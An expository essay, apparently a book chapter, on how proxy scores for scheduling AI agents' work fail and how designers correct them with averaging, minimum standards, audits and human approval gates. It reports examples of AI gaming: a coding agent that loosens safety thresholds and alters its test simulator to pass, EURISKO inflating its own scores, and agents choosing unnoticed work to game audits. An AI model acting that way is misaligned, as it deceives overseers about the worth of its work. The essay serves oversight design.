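Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe. In their model, the designer fixes an objective that judges only outcomes, and a very capable agent maximises it. Their example is a coding agent for an electricity company that must reduce the number of outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing. The company could forbid either trick once it knew about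 it, but there are too many tricks to list in advance.

Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits, which in the simplest case is

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

Here *s* is the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* is the required chance of a safe result, and *p* is the chance that a given outcome is attainable. The bracket is the information needed to pick out safe outcomes, and the factor 1/*p* is there because most of them may be unattainable, so the designer has to cover many. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the required chance is 90 percent and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 8.5 million bits, or roughly one megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts because they suppose that a single safe outcome may take terabytes to specify, with millions or billions of outcomes to cover.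 Their conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are.

The theorem also assumes that learning the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people's preferences are related, and someone who minds a leaked password will probably mind a leaked address. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal worth, and argue that the amount stays large if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. But a large group might nearly always contain some attainable outcome, which would greatly reduce the amount.

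They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however little information the designer supplies, some proxy at some level of optimisation pressure does better than acting with no information. The result doesn't show how to find that level or how large the gain is. The other remedy they discuss is to keep updating the objective from feedback. Their theorems don't cover this, but most queue designers can already do it.

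### Changing the measure

Adding a second measure to a score helps most when the two measures' errors are unrelated. In the example where half of a high score is noise, averaging three independent estimates raises the mean worth of the top tenth from 1.24 to 1.52. The median gives about 1.46, but it protects against a single enormous error. If a misplaced decimal point makes the estimates 4, 5 and 5,000, the average is about 1,670 and the median is 5.

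Combining measures of *different* qualities is harder, because a weighted sum lets a system trade one for another. Suppose an agent has eight hours to divide between fixing faults and checking the fixes, and the value of the day's work is the hours of fixing multiplied by the hours of checking. If the score counts each hour of fixing double, the agent scores highest by fixing for all eight hours, which makes the work worthless. Equal weights give every division the same score, so the agent has no reason to choose the best one, which is four hours of each.

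A minimum standard works better here. If the agent has to check for at least three hours and is then scored on fixing, it fixes for five hours, and the work is worth 15 out of a possible 16. With a minimum of either one hour or seven hours, the work is worth only 7. Jarmak applies the same idea to choosing between systems, by first ruling out those below a minimum accuracy or above a maximum cost. Minimum standards give people and agents no reason to do better than the minimum, so results may cluster just above it, as with waiting times in English hospitals. A standard applied to incoming tasks can also shut out good work. If the scheduler accepts only complete bug reports, a hurried two-line warning about a data leak may never enter the queue.

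Some scores improve when the system stops counting the same thing several times. SAP's Task Manager merges related events into one task. Dhanyamraju and colleagues report that, in their simulations with 200 agents, this design made answers about related events over 20 percentage points more complete, though their measure didn't penalise false or irrelevant additions. Merging can also hide a second fault inside a ticket about the first.

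Designers can also use audited outcomes to revise the score. If an audit finds that database projects are worth twice as much as other tasks with the same score, designers can raise the database projects' scores. When the score predicts the wrong outcome altogether, such as medical spending instead of health, relabelling the training data fixes the problem more directly.

But once designers use an audit to revise the score, they can't use the same audit to test the revision. Suppose a designer tries twenty new rules that are all equally good, and the audit estimates the worth of each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The rule with the highest estimate will appear, on average, about 0.19 better than it is. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to rules instead of tasks. The designer should revise the score with one part of the audit and test it with another. At the earlier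 rate of one random task a day, collecting two samples of 88 tasks would take about six months instead of three.

Even with fresh samples, the audited outcome becomes a target when it affects the score. If agents gain priority for code changes that are still in place after 30 days, they have a reason to work on features that nobody uses, where bad changes are unlikely to be noticed or reversed. The audit results would then look excellent. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one outcome, such as interviews with a few customers, out of both the score and the agents' rewards.

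### Which decisions should people make?

People should make some decisions instead of the scheduler. They should decide whether to take actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's records, because a later audit can't repair the damage. They should also resolve conflicts over goals, such as whether a large customer's request should delay repairs for many small customers, because data about past tasks can't settle them. People should also approve changes to the scoring rule, since a system that can change how it scores its own work can inflate its scores, as happened in EURISKO when a heuristic took credit for others' discoveries.

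Reviewing a decision can prevent a mistake only if the system can't go ahead after a rejection. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which may record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where the rejection blocks the action. She suggests giving agents more authority one kind of action at a time. A good record on one kind doesn't count as evidence for another, and some actions always need approval.

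Human review takes people's time, and Jarmak notes that review capacity was already scarce before agents began to produce code. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of ten decisions a day and nine arrive, with random arrivals and review times. In a standard queueing model, each decision then takes an average of 1/(10 − 9) = 1 day, including the wait. At nine and a half arrivals a day it takes two days, and at more than ten the backlog grows without limit.

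The reviewers' backlog then needs its own priority rule, which has the same problems as the first. Overloaded reviewers may pick the easy cases, as the emergency doctors did, or approve work without reading it. Their judgement may also add little, as in the American health programme.

Sending people fewer and more important decisions helps. Suppose a routine change has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 (an expected loss of 5), while a deletion has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000 (an expected loss of 100). If both take fifteen minutes to review, the reviewer should look at the deletion first and perhaps skip the routine change. A company can also stop agents from starting new work while too many decisions are waiting. This leaves some agents idle, but their work would only have made the backlog longer.

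### Is every correction another proxy?

The table matches the corrections to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants. The last two rows cover corrections that don't belong to any one variant.

| Failure | Corrections | Main cost | When they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Shrinkage; averaging independent estimates | More estimates; work that is hard to assess waits | The estimates share an error |
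| Extremal | Medians; quantilizers; early stopping | Some of the best work loses priority | The trusted distribution or the assumed error is wrong |
| Causal | Scoring a divided job as one task; protected code; audits on fresh samples | Less freedom for the system; slower revisions | Nobody notices what has changed |
| Adversarial | Pricing; minimum standards; approval by people | Charges or delays for honest users | Users differ in wealth; reviewers are overloaded |
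| Score predicts the wrong outcome | Relabelling | Collecting better outcomes | The new outcome has the same bias |
| Unknown or mixed | Absolute ageing; reserved time; lotteries | Less important work gets some of the time | Overload continues; people exploit age or class |

Each of these corrections relies on another proxy. A task's age doesn't measure its worth, a minimum of three hours' checking doesn't guarantee careful checking, and even an audited outcome only stands in for what customers needed. A designer therefore can't eliminate proxy failures by adding one more measure.

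A correction can be useful without measuring what the work is worth. The limit on waiting under absolute ageing holds however wrong the scores are, because the proof uses only starting scores, arrival times and lengths. The quantilizer's bound holds for any non-negative hidden cost. These guarantees are modest, but they hold even if the designer doesn't know which error the score contains.

Corrections that measure a task's worth help if they fail on different tasks from the priority score. Suppose the score badly misjudges one task in ten, and a second check catches 80 percent of those mistakes. Only one task in fifty then gets through with a serious error. If the check comes from the same model and misses whatever the score misses, the rate stays at one in ten despite the money spent on the check.

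The losses from corrections also compound, so five corrections that each give up 5 percent of the work's value leave about 77 percent of it. A designer with limited time should therefore start with the failures an audit has found, and keep the broader limits for harm that is too serious to wait for an audit to find.
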